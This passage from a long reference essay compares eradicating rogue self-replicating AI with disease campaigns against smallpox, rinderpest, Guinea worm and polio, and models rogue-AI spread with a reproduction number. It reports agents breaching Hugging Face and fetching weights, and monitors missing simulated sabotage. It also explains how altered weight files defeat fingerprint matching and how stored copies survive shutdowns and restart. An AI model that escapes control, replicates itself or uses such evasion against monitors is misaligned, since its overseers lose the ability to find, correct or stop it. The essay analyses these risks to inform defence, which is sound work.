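Some people who hold this position do not think society should aim for zero rogue AIs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic AI risks. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They describe what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. For stored copies, resilience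 would mean accepting some restarts and making sure none does much damage. That is control on Dowdle's ladder, and it could be a sensible goal even if eradication is impossible.

The stronger claim, that stored copies would not obstruct eradication either, rests on three empirical claims. One is that restarts that lead to rogue AI will be rare. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control. If most people who restart a dangerous model want to keep control of it, many restarts will be misuse and will never produce a rogue system.

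However, restarts would have to be extremely rare for rarity alone to make stored copies matter little. In the earlier illustration, defenders faced 29 expected restarts, and with R at 1.1, about 18% of restarts led to a growing population. To keep the chance of even one growing population below 5%, the expected number of restarts would have to be about 0.3, a hundred times lower.

The position also depends on old models becoming harmless quickly. If R for restarted copies fell below 1 after one year instead of four, eight or nine of the 29 restarts would still happen within that year, and the chance that at least one started a growing population would be nearly 80%. Fast ageing helps much more if the model is already old when defenders shut down the last running system, or if defenders can keep restarts especially rare in the early years.

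The outcome therefore depends mostly on the defenders. If they can hold R well below 1 from the start, every outbreak ends by itself and the number of restarts matters much less. An R just below 1 would be less safe, because at 0.9 each restart would lead to ten running systems on average, and 29 restarts would lead to 290.

The kind of defence that keeps R down also matters. Responding to the worm experiment in *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act as white blood cells against hostile ones. If old models were harmless only because these agents kept patrolling, the result would be elimination. But if companies' ordinary security were enough to stop a restarted model, officials could end the special campaign against it and leave the remaining files in place.

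## The case for locking up the stocks and eradicating the rest

Eradication might still be possible even if some copies of a dangerous model survive. On this middle view, defenders would shut down every running system, guard the stored weights they know about, and make it hard for anyone with another copy to get the hardware to run it. The polio campaign similarly combines vaccination to stop the virus circulating with strict containment of laboratory samples.

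Guarding a stock is compatible with eradication, at least on a small scale. For smallpox, security at a few known laboratories replaced a worldwide campaign. If the last copies of a rogue model were in a few secure data centres, officials could end countermeasures almost everywhere else. But if they had to police every powerful chip in the world indefinitely, the result would be elimination rather than eradication. Eradication therefore depends largely on how many copies are outside guarded sites.

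### Keeping the weights in few places

The simplest way to limit stray copies is never to publish the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments agree not to allow the release of models above certain capability thresholds, such as a model with the skills of an expert virologist. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The rule is part of a wider plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states by tracking chips, protecting weights and research ideas, and building safeguards into the models the public can use.

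To prevent rogue AI from returning, the threshold would have to cover any model that can sustain itself. Barnett points out that some such models might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. A rule aimed only at preventing catastrophe would allow their release, yet they would still count as cases in an eradication campaign. The threshold would also need a safety margin, because people can improve a published model with further training and better scaffolding.

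A ban on release keeps dangerous weights off new disks but doesn't remove them from the disks that already hold them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) leaves out public models because securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it.

For weights that are still private, RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it adds |
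|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights stay on servers, and the company monitors copies across its network |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
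| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Except for production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

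They also disagreed about the limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective. Its value depends partly on the model's size. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, copying out the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 16 days, while a two-gigabyte model would take 33 minutes. The limit therefore gives the least protection against theft of small models, which are the easiest to hide and restart.

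RAND also warns that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy, however well the main one is protected, so it wants companies to start gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems at level 2. A company can move an offline disk into a vault if it has a record of the disk, but it would miss one that an engineer made and forgot.

Hendrycks and his co-authors aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is close to RAND's level 3. They do not try to keep out the most capable states, because they think that would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. If they are right, an eradication plan has to allow for stolen copies held by rival governments. Those governments would presumably guard their copies too, but nobody else could check whether they did.

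The same authors suggest that companies could declare, truthfully or as a bluff, that they had planted backdoors in their weights, so that a thief who used the weights might be exposed to attack. Unlike most of these measures, a real backdoor would be copied along with the file, even onto a disk kept offline. It would help against a restarted copy only if defenders could reach the running system and further training had not removed the backdoor.

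Even perfect security for model weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train them. In a follow-up report, RAND describes these algorithmic insights as harder to protect because they are spread more widely. Someone with this knowledge and enough chips could train a similar model without access to the original weights.

### Matching fingerprints on public sites

Public sites for sharing models could remove the known files of a dangerous model and block new uploads of them. To recognise a file, a site can calculate its fingerprint with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files always produce the same number, and different files almost never do. The site can then compare each upload's fingerprint with a list of forbidden ones, without keeping the dangerous files itself.

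The method fails as soon as someone changes the file. Hash functions are designed to produce an unrelated fingerprint after even a one-bit change, so that nobody can forge a match. Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 rewrites almost the whole file, and further training changes many of the numbers slightly. The model still works after either change, but its fingerprint is new. Converting the file to another format, splitting it differently or adding one meaningless byte also changes the fingerprint. Or an uploader could publish only an adapter, for people who already have the base model.

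A site could compare the weights directly instead of their fingerprints. This would catch many altered copies, because rounding or light retraining changes the weights only slightly. But an uploader can shuffle the units within a layer and adjust the neighbouring layers to match. The model then gives the same outputs, but its weights look very different from the originals when compared position by position. A more elaborate check could undo the shuffling, but no check of the contents works on an encrypted file without the key.

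Matching would still be worth doing. It would stop casual downloads and stop agents from fetching weights from Hugging Face, as a few of Palisade's did. It cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, so it would slow the growth of the stock without reducing it.

### Denying hardware to a restarted copy

Hardware controls leave stored weights in place but are meant to prevent them from being run again. This approach is attractive because processors are expensive physical objects that few factories can make, whereas anyone can copy a file.

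Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would verify the disposal of old chips. The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays from several landmarks, and it could shut down after crossing a forbidden border.

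Chips could also require regular permission to keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the technology into all the most advanced ones.

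Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is running. A company with properly licensed chips, or one of its employees, could restart a forbidden model on them. To prevent this, Barnett writes, monitors would have to detect forbidden workloads or verify that the chips run only approved models. He thinks the available methods still need to progress beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

Barnett also recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power in the cloud. The chips would then stay in a small number of large data centres, and cloud providers would be well placed to check their customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend identity checks for access to AI services with dangerous capabilities, and cloud providers could apply similar checks to anyone renting processors. These checks would be a real obstacle to an AI system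 that has no legal identity. They would be less effective against a person who shows a genuine passport and lies about what the processors are for, or a system that breaks into an existing customer's account.

The effectiveness of these measures depends on the chips already in circulation. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier, but Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records and that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Firmware updates could add some controls to existing chips if their owners install them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and to improve as owners replace old hardware, but do not claim that they would be perfectly secure.

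### Emergency measures against running systems

If a restarted system did get hardware, defenders would have to stop it. AI companies are building shutdown systems, but Axios says there is no single button or plug. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face in 2026.

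Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether monitors notice sabotage. It ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A product from the software company MuleSoft blocks the credentials that an agent needs for its task. All of these tools assume that the agent runs inside, or depends on, systems that the operator controls. Someone who restarts a stored copy on their own computer can leave the tools out.

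*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options" without asking whether they would work.

Gruetzemacher noted that the hunter/killer AI might have to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI it hunts. Vermeer sees one advantage for the hunter, which is that its owners could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for processors. He considers specialised AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, though still highly speculative. A hunter that travels through networks cannot reach a copy on an unplugged disk. It could catch the rogue AI after someone restarted it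 from that disk, but only if the hunter's owners kept it searching.

Shutting down the internet would take hold of a different part of the problem, the links between machines. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
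- Authorities could disable the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have American headquarters. Stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
- People could physically disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, along with important undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

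Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to eradicate it without the internet. The shutdown would not affect copies on offline disks. The owners could still restart the AI from those disks or carry them to another machine, although a restarted AI would have more difficulty spreading.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage even an unconnected disk. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about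 150. Other nuclear powers might well mistake the explosions for a first strike.

Even then, an unplugged disk would be hard to damage, because long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones and the damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on. Vermeer mentions that one way a rogue AI might survive is by being restored from backups. In that case, the attack would have crippled the power and communications that people needed to fight it. He concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and plan joint responses before a crisis.

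### When ordinary machines are enough

The main objection to the middle position is that hardware controls stop working once a dangerous model can run on ordinary machines. A government might notice someone assembling the 18 or more processors that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs, but a licensing system for advanced chips would not cover the cheap TV boxes that Anthropic's researchers used to run a smaller model.

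More efficient training adds to the problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 processors to train today would take one processor after about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two years at the fast rate. Locking up the original weights would then achieve little, because many people could train an equivalent model.

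Supporters of hardware controls can reply that the controls still limit how many copies run and how fast. That would reduce the damage, but limiting the number of copies does not by itself eradicate them. If uncontrolled machines have room for 100,000 copies, the limit hardly affects a population of ten, which can grow until it runs short of space.

Controls help with eradication if they make each new machine harder to obtain, because that lowers R. Suppose that they close off a fraction c of the machines a system would otherwise capture, and that it has time for only a fixed number of attempts before defenders remove it. Then:

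new R = old R × (1 − c)

The population shrinks if c is greater than 1 − 1/R. The same formula gives the share of people that a simple vaccination campaign has to immunise. With an R of 1.9, as in the earlier calculation for a two-day doubling time, defenders would have to close off about 47% of the machines. With an R of 5, they would have to close off 80%. Controls on hardware would have less effect on a system that can keep searching until it finds an open machine, so they work best alongside fast removal.

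For small models, most of the machines to close off would be home computers, cheap devices and neglected servers. Chip licences and cloud identity checks do not cover these machines, so closing them off would depend on passwords, software updates and internet providers that disconnect infected customers.

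## What animal reservoirs taught disease eradicators

Disease eradicators have faced a version of the neglected-machine problem. They can clear an infection from everyone they set out to protect and then see it return from animals that nobody had treated or counted. Infection in animals ended the campaign to eradicate yellow fever and may yet cause the one against Guinea worm to fail. But rinderpest, a cattle disease, has been eradicated even though wild buffalo could catch it.

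### When a host counts as a reservoir

Biologists long used "reservoir" loosely, sometimes to mean any natural host and sometimes only a host that the infection did not harm. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) proposed defining a reservoir relative to a target population, the one that somebody wants to protect. Under this definition, a reservoir is one or more connected populations or environments in which the pathogen can persist permanently and from which it reaches the target.

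In a small closed population, the number of infected hosts sometimes drops so low that the infection dies out by chance. The critical community size is the smallest closed population in which the pathogen can persist indefinitely. Haydon and colleagues call a population above that size a maintenance population. Two or more smaller populations can also sustain a pathogen together if they keep infecting each other. Vaccination makes persistence less likely because it effectively shrinks the population.

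A host species can have many cases of a disease without sustaining it. In Zimbabwe, jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed rabies cases in animals, but dogs may have kept reinfecting them. Haydon and colleagues suggest testing this by vaccinating dogs on a large scale. If rabies then persists in jackals, they can sustain it without dogs, perhaps together with other wild carnivores.

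A wrong guess about a disease's reservoir can do serious harm. In the 1950s, researchers found the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness in a single bushbuck, a kind of antelope. Officials assumed wildlife was the main reservoir and had large numbers of wild animals killed. Researchers did not identify cattle as reservoir hosts until 1966, and current programmes treat cattle with drugs.

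Haydon and colleagues describe three tactics, each of which demands more knowledge than the one before:

- Target control protects the target population directly, for instance by vaccinating people, and requires no knowledge of the reservoir.
- Blocking cuts the route between the reservoir and the target. Game fences that keep buffalo away from cattle are an example, and they work only if officials know which animals pass the infection on.
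- Reservoir control attacks the infection where it persists, so officials have to know which populations sustain it.

If the reservoir can sustain the pathogen by itself, controlling infection in the target population and blocking transmission from the reservoir have to continue forever. In Dowdle's hierarchy, these measures achieve elimination at best.

### What makes a disease eradicable

The Dahlem Workshop, which produced the ladder, also agreed on three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated. Dowdle lists them as an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test that detects infections capable of spreading, and a life cycle that depends on humans. The last means that the agent has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

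Dowdle qualifies the last condition by saying that an independent reservoir is "not an absolute barrier" if people have effective tools against it. He also warns that a judgement about eradicability can change completely, because research may produce new tools or an obstacle may turn out to be smaller in practice than in theory.

The decision to attempt eradication depends on more than biology. Money spent on eradication could go to other health projects, or to keeping the disease under control. Political support has to last throughout, and a strategy needs to succeed in a limited area before anyone tries it worldwide. In 1993, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication assessed more than 80 infectious diseases against its criteria and judged only six eradicable.

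### Smallpox, yellow fever and rinderpest

When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, the disease still struck an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The vaccine was effective, and the rash made patients easy to recognise. Health workers could find a patient, vaccinate the people nearby and wait for the chain of infection to end. Because the virus had no animal host, animals could not start a new one.

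The Rockefeller Foundation had similar hopes for yellow fever. It began fieldwork in Ecuador in 1918, assuming that the virus passed only between people and one species of mosquito that lives in towns. If workers removed that mosquito from a few large cities, the disease should die out everywhere else. In 1932, investigators found yellow fever in a rural valley in Brazil that had none of these mosquitoes. Forest mosquitoes were carrying the virus among monkeys, and people caught it when they went near the forest.

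The work in the cities was still very valuable, and Brazil had its last outbreak from the town mosquito in 1942. But nobody could vaccinate the monkeys or clear the forest of mosquitoes, so yellow fever could not be eradicated. Forest mosquitoes infected more than 2,000 people in Brazil between 2016 and 2018. Haydon and colleagues use human vaccination against yellow fever as their example of target control.

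Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle in huge numbers, looked at least as difficult to eradicate because it also infected buffalo, giraffes, wildebeest and other wild animals that nobody could vaccinate. But after cattle around the Serengeti were vaccinated in the 1950s and 1960s, the virus disappeared from the wildebeest too, because they had been catching it from cattle and could not keep it circulating among themselves. The number of wildebeest grew from roughly 250,000 in the early 1960s to more than a million by the late 1970s.

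The last known outbreak of rinderpest occurred in 2001, among wild buffalo in Kenya, and it died out. International authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011. In Haydon and colleagues' terms, wild animals could be a source of infection for cattle without being a maintenance population. Eradicators therefore had to reach only enough of the hosts that kept the virus going, rather than every host.

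### Guinea worm in dogs

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister and releases new larvae when the person cools the wound in water. There is no vaccine or medicine, so the campaign relies on water filters, larvicide, health education and cash rewards for reporting cases. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to ten in 2025.

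When the global programme to eradicate Guinea worm began in 1980, scientists knew that the worm could infect dogs in the laboratory, but natural infections were rare. The one historical precedent was encouraging, because infections in dogs in Uzbekistan stopped after the Soviet Union eliminated the worm among people there in the 1930s (Carter Center, *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #322*, 2025). Rinderpest in wildebeest followed the same pattern.

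Since 2012, transmission among dogs, at first mainly in Chad, has complicated the Guinea worm campaign, and infected animals now far outnumber infected people. The figures below come from the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026), which reports the counts countries presented at their annual review in April. The combined row for Ethiopia and South Sudan in 2024 gives the totals minus the other countries' counts.

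| Country | People, 2024 | People, 2025 | Animals, 2024 | Animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 9 | 4 | 281 | 146 |
| Cameroon | 0 | 0 | 310 | 445 |
| Angola | 0 | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 0 | 28 | 17 |
| Ethiopia and South Sudan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 664 | 684 |

Cameroon provides the best evidence that dogs and cats can sustain the worm. It reported no human cases in 2024 or 2025, yet animal infections rose by 44%. Because the worm takes about a year to mature, most of the animals counted in 2025 must have picked up larvae around 2024, when no known patient was releasing any. Some infections may have come across the border from Chad, and health workers may have missed one or two patients, but people can hardly have driven the increase.

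Wild animals appear to matter less. Chad found Guinea worm in only 12 wild animals between 2014 and 2024, and in none in 2025, according to the Carter Center (2026). Genetic analysis in South Sudan found no separate wildlife lineage of the worm. Such a lineage might be expected if wild animals had long sustained it on their own.

Dogs are much easier to reach than forest monkeys because most dogs have owners. In 2025, people in 777 high-risk villages in Chad tied up dogs and cats to keep them away from water, and workers treated ponds with larvicide in 638 villages. Chad's dog infections have fallen by 92% since 2020, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). This supports Dowdle's point that people can sometimes attack a reservoir directly.

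The results for 2026 are mixed. Cameroon's provisional count of infections fell from 151 in the first quarter of 2025 to 52 in the same quarter of 2026. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reports that officials in Angola's Cunene province counted 94 infected animals and two infected people between January and August, 26 more infections than a year earlier. In the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari, animal infections fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, then rose to 32 in 2026. Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reports that owners and health workers were isolating too few of the infected animals.

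The last infections also take a lot of work to find. National programmes investigated more than a million rumours in 2025 and confirmed 694 infections, an average of more than 1,400 investigations per infection. The work cannot stop early, because the disease can return to a country that has eliminated it. Cameroon eliminated the disease in 1997 and received WHO certification in 2007, but found the worm again in 2019 after it came in from Chad. In its summary for 2025, WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* says that eradication has taken longer than anyone expected and that the target "still feels some distance away".

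### The criteria applied to rogue AI

The table applies the criteria to a population of rogue AI systems. The verdicts are this reference's own judgements.

| Criterion | What it would mean for rogue AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effective intervention | Defenders can stop running systems from spreading | Met for single known machines, unknown for whole networks |
| Practical diagnostic | Defenders can find any running system that might spread, in every country | Failed so far |
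| No other host or environment | The population cannot sustain itself on machines that defenders do not reach | Unknown |
| Economic case | Eradication is worth more than permanent control | Unknown |
| Political commitment | Governments cooperate until the last system is gone | Unknown |

Defenders who know that a machine is running a rogue system can switch it off and wipe it, but this does not show that they can stop the system from spreading. Dowdle's workshop wanted a strategy that had worked in a defined area, and the replication experiments did not test one. The lack of anything like a vaccine need not prevent eradication, since the Guinea worm campaign has made its progress so far by filtering water, applying larvicide and tethering animals.

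Detection is the weakest point. Smallpox causes symptoms within weeks and Guinea worm within about a year, and villagers can recognise both and have every reason to report them. The owner of a TV box may not notice a rogue system running on it, and neither company monitoring nor chip tracking would detect it. A test also has to raise few false alarms, because otherwise nearly every report will be wrong once real cases become rare.

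Whether rogue AI has an independent reservoir depends on how well it can spread among neglected devices. Take the target population to be the well-managed computers that hospitals, companies and governments rely on. Suppose, with invented figures, that each rogue system creates an average of 0.5 successors on machines of its own kind and 0.6 on the other kind:

successors per system = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1

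The population can grow even though neither kind of machine could sustain it alone. If defenders secure all the well-managed computers, the systems on neglected devices average only 0.5 successors each and die out, as rinderpest did. But if systems on neglected devices averaged 1.2 successors on other neglected devices, securing the well-managed computers would protect only those computers, and the population would survive elsewhere, as yellow fever did in the forest.

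Nobody has measured these figures. Zhou and Freeman showed that a model can run on TV boxes, but finding a rogue system on one would prove no more than the bushbuck did. The plan for Zimbabwe's dogs suggests a better test. Defenders could clear and protect the well-managed computers first, which they would want to do anyway, and then see whether infections on neglected devices fade. They would need a way to count those infections, so the missing diagnostic is an obstacle here too.

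A country cannot be certified free of Guinea worm while the worm survives in its dogs. Likewise, a rogue system on a neglected device, such as a forgotten TV box, would count as a case in an eradication campaign even if it never spread to a hospital's computers.

Much of the defence against rogue AI would have to continue after eradication, because software updates and network monitoring also protect against ordinary criminals. Eradication would save money mainly by ending special measures, such as strict chip licensing or constant patrols by defensive AI, but its final stage could be expensive. The Carter Center alone has put $500 million into fighting Guinea worm, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*, and the disease has still not been eradicated.

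Politics can hold up a campaign that has good tools. In Mali, insecurity left only 76% of the places with Guinea worm accessible in 2025. No government or business wants to keep Guinea worms, but many people would have legitimate uses for a model that had once gone rogue, and some might refuse to give it up.

### How stored weights differ from infected animals

An infected dog can spread Guinea worm by walking into a pond, so someone has to tie the dog up to prevent this. If everyone did nothing, the worm would keep spreading, whereas a stored copy of a model's weights would stay where it was.

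A stored model file survives more easily than a Guinea worm. The worm must reach a new host within roughly a year or its line ends, so a complete break in transmission lasting somewhat longer than that would eradicate it. Once few hosts remain, it may also die out by chance. A stored file survives without infecting anything, so it has no such deadline, and the idea of a critical community size does not apply to it. One intact copy preserves the model as well as a thousand do, although a thousand give more people the opportunity to restart it.

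Whether a file of stored model weights counts as a reservoir depends on the definition. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, defines a reservoir as an ecological system in which an infectious agent survives indefinitely. If "ecological system" can be stretched to cover a disk in a vault, the disk qualifies even if nobody ever touches it. Haydon and colleagues also require transmission to the target. They would not call hyenas in the Serengeti a reservoir of rabies unless the distinct strain there were shown to cause disease in another species. By that standard, a locked-up file becomes part of a reservoir only if there is a way for it to get out and run.

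The stricter definition is more useful because it draws attention to the people and programs that connect a file to a working computer. Defenders who cannot find every copy may still be able to block restarts, much as a fence can protect cattle from a disease that buffalo still carry. Like the fence, the block would have to stay in place for as long as usable copies survived.

Stored weights are therefore more like virus samples in a laboratory freezer, or dormant seeds in soil, than infected animals. A rogue system running unnoticed on a neglected device is closer to Chad's dogs. Gruetzemacher's scenario falls between the two, since the weights are dormant but a small program is still running, set to restart them. Defenders could treat that program like an infected animal and try to find it before it does so. Removing it would leave the weights on the devices, where a person could still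 restart them.

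## Poliovirus in laboratories, vaccines and long-term carriers

The campaign against polio has to deal with stored virus and infected people at the same time. When it began in 1988, there were about 350,000 cases a year in 176 countries. By 2023 there were 12 cases, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities*. Poliovirus has three types. Health authorities declared wild type 2 eradicated in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019, so only type 1 still spreads in its wild form.

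Polio can return in four ways to a place that has eliminated the wild virus. Travellers can bring it from a country where it still spreads. The weakened live virus in the oral vaccine can regain its ability to paralyse as it passes from person to person. People with certain immune deficiencies can carry and shed the virus for years. The virus can also escape from laboratories and vaccine factories that keep stocks of it.

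### Importation from the last two countries

Wild polio paralysed a child in Malawi in 2021, and neighbouring Mozambique had eight more cases in 2022, according to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026). The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) reports that the virus had come from Pakistan and that the outbreak was not officially over until 2024. It also notes an importation into Germany.

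The table gives wild polio cases by country. Afghanistan's figure for 2026 runs to 23 October and comes from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan's is the national count as of 1 December and comes from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 2 | 6 | 25 | 21 | 42 |
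| Pakistan | 20 | 6 | 74 | 31 | 11 |
| Mozambique | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 | 53 |

The Afghan figure is less certain than the others. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42* (2026) says it needs confirmation, partly because WHO's August update gave a different number and partly because the Afghan health ministry has reportedly questioned some of the cases. The ministry's doubts are the better reason for caution, since the count would have been lower in August anyway.

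Afghan officials blame the increase on the large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) points to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination, in place since September 2024. The ban alone can hardly explain the doubling, because it was also in force in 2025, when cases fell slightly. But it probably left more children unprotected when the refugees arrived.

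Near the end of the polio eradication campaign, case counts are a poor guide to how much virus remains because most infected people are not paralysed. Type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, so the 12 cases in 2023, which could make the campaign look nearly finished, imply roughly 2,400 infections. Type 2 paralyses about one in 2,000. Health workers therefore also test sewage, which can reveal the virus before anyone is paralysed.

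The Global Commission concluded in November 2025 that Afghanistan and Pakistan were highly unlikely to stop transmission by the end of 2026. Even if they did, the Commission could not certify eradication before 2029.

### When vaccine virus regains its strength

The oral polio vaccine contains live virus weakened by mutations. The virus multiplies in a vaccinated child and can spread to other people. As it multiplies, it keeps mutating and can lose the mutations that weakened it. Within weeks it may paralyse the vaccinated child or a close contact. If it reaches a community where few people are immune, it can keep spreading until it transmits and paralyses just as wild virus does. Specialists then call it circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. The injected vaccine contains killed virus, which cannot revert.

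Laboratories can estimate how long such a virus has been spreading by examining a stretch of about 900 genetic letters, roughly 1% of which change each year. A virus that differs from the vaccine strain by 27 letters has therefore been multiplying for about three years. If nobody detected related viruses during that time, surveillance must have missed them.

By 2015 wild type 2 poliovirus was gone, but the oral vaccine still contained a type 2 component. *OPV Cessation*, published by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, attributes over 90% of circulating vaccine-derived cases to that component. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine without type 2 and were supposed to destroy any remaining stocks of the old one. They also had to give children at least one dose of the killed vaccine to limit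 paralysis if type 2 returned.

Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, described the switch as a major achievement for the programme. He later co-wrote the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which called it a failure. In roughly six years before the switch, type 2 vaccine-derived virus caused 318 cases in 15 countries. In the eight years after it, the virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

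The early optimism was understandable because only four countries had outbreaks in the first two years, and Pakistan and Syria soon stopped theirs. Cases then rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. By the fourth year, more than 80% of children in the affected age group had no protection against type 2 infection.

Leftover vaccine was one possible source of the outbreaks. Several countries still had vials of the old vaccine more than three months after the switch, and a draft annex published by GPEI (2024) described this as key to the overall failure. The final evaluation listed the vials as only one of ten contributing factors and said they might have started at least one outbreak. Its main explanation was that vaccination campaigns were too late, too small or too poorly run to stop outbreaks once they had begun. For 44% of the detections in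 the fourth year, the next local vaccination round came more than three months later.

Leftover vials correspond to the stored copies in the earlier model of rogue AI, and R determined what happened after one got out. The polio evidence suggests that a high R did more damage than the leftover stock. It also gives a reason to worry about scaling back efforts too early. Nigeria became worse at responding to outbreaks after it eliminated wild polio and cut back its preventive campaigns, while Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were still fighting the wild virus, stopped type 2 outbreaks.

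The response caused many of the new outbreaks because health workers fought type 2 with another live type 2 vaccine, which could also revert where too few children received it. Vaccine-derived type 2 emerged 26 separate times in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during the eight years, and 22 of those emergences came from vaccine used inside the country. Using AI agents to fight rogue AI carries a comparable risk, since any agents that escaped control would start new lineages.

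Since 2021 countries have been using nOPV2, a type 2 oral vaccine that scientists redesigned to make reversion less likely. Some countries delayed their response to outbreaks while they waited for the safer vaccine. Molodecky and Sutter found that new outbreaks continued to appear despite extensive use of nOPV2, though they considered the failure to stop existing ones more serious.

Case numbers have fallen since then. The Global Commission reports 448 cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio in 2024 and 161 in 2025 by mid-November. Progress in 2026 looks slower. The Pan American Health Organization's *Global surveillance indicators* (2026), published in June, lists 66 vaccine-derived cases of all types so far that year, compared with 70 at the same point in 2025. By 25 November, South Sudan alone had reported 20 cases of type 1 and seven of type 2, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026).

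GPEI will eventually have to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine too, and its planners currently assume this will happen in 2031. Molodecky and Sutter recommend waiting until the programme has eradicated wild polio and shown that it can end vaccine-derived outbreaks within six months. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. A second failed withdrawal would be worse than the first because type 1 paralyses ten times the proportion of infected people that type 2 does.

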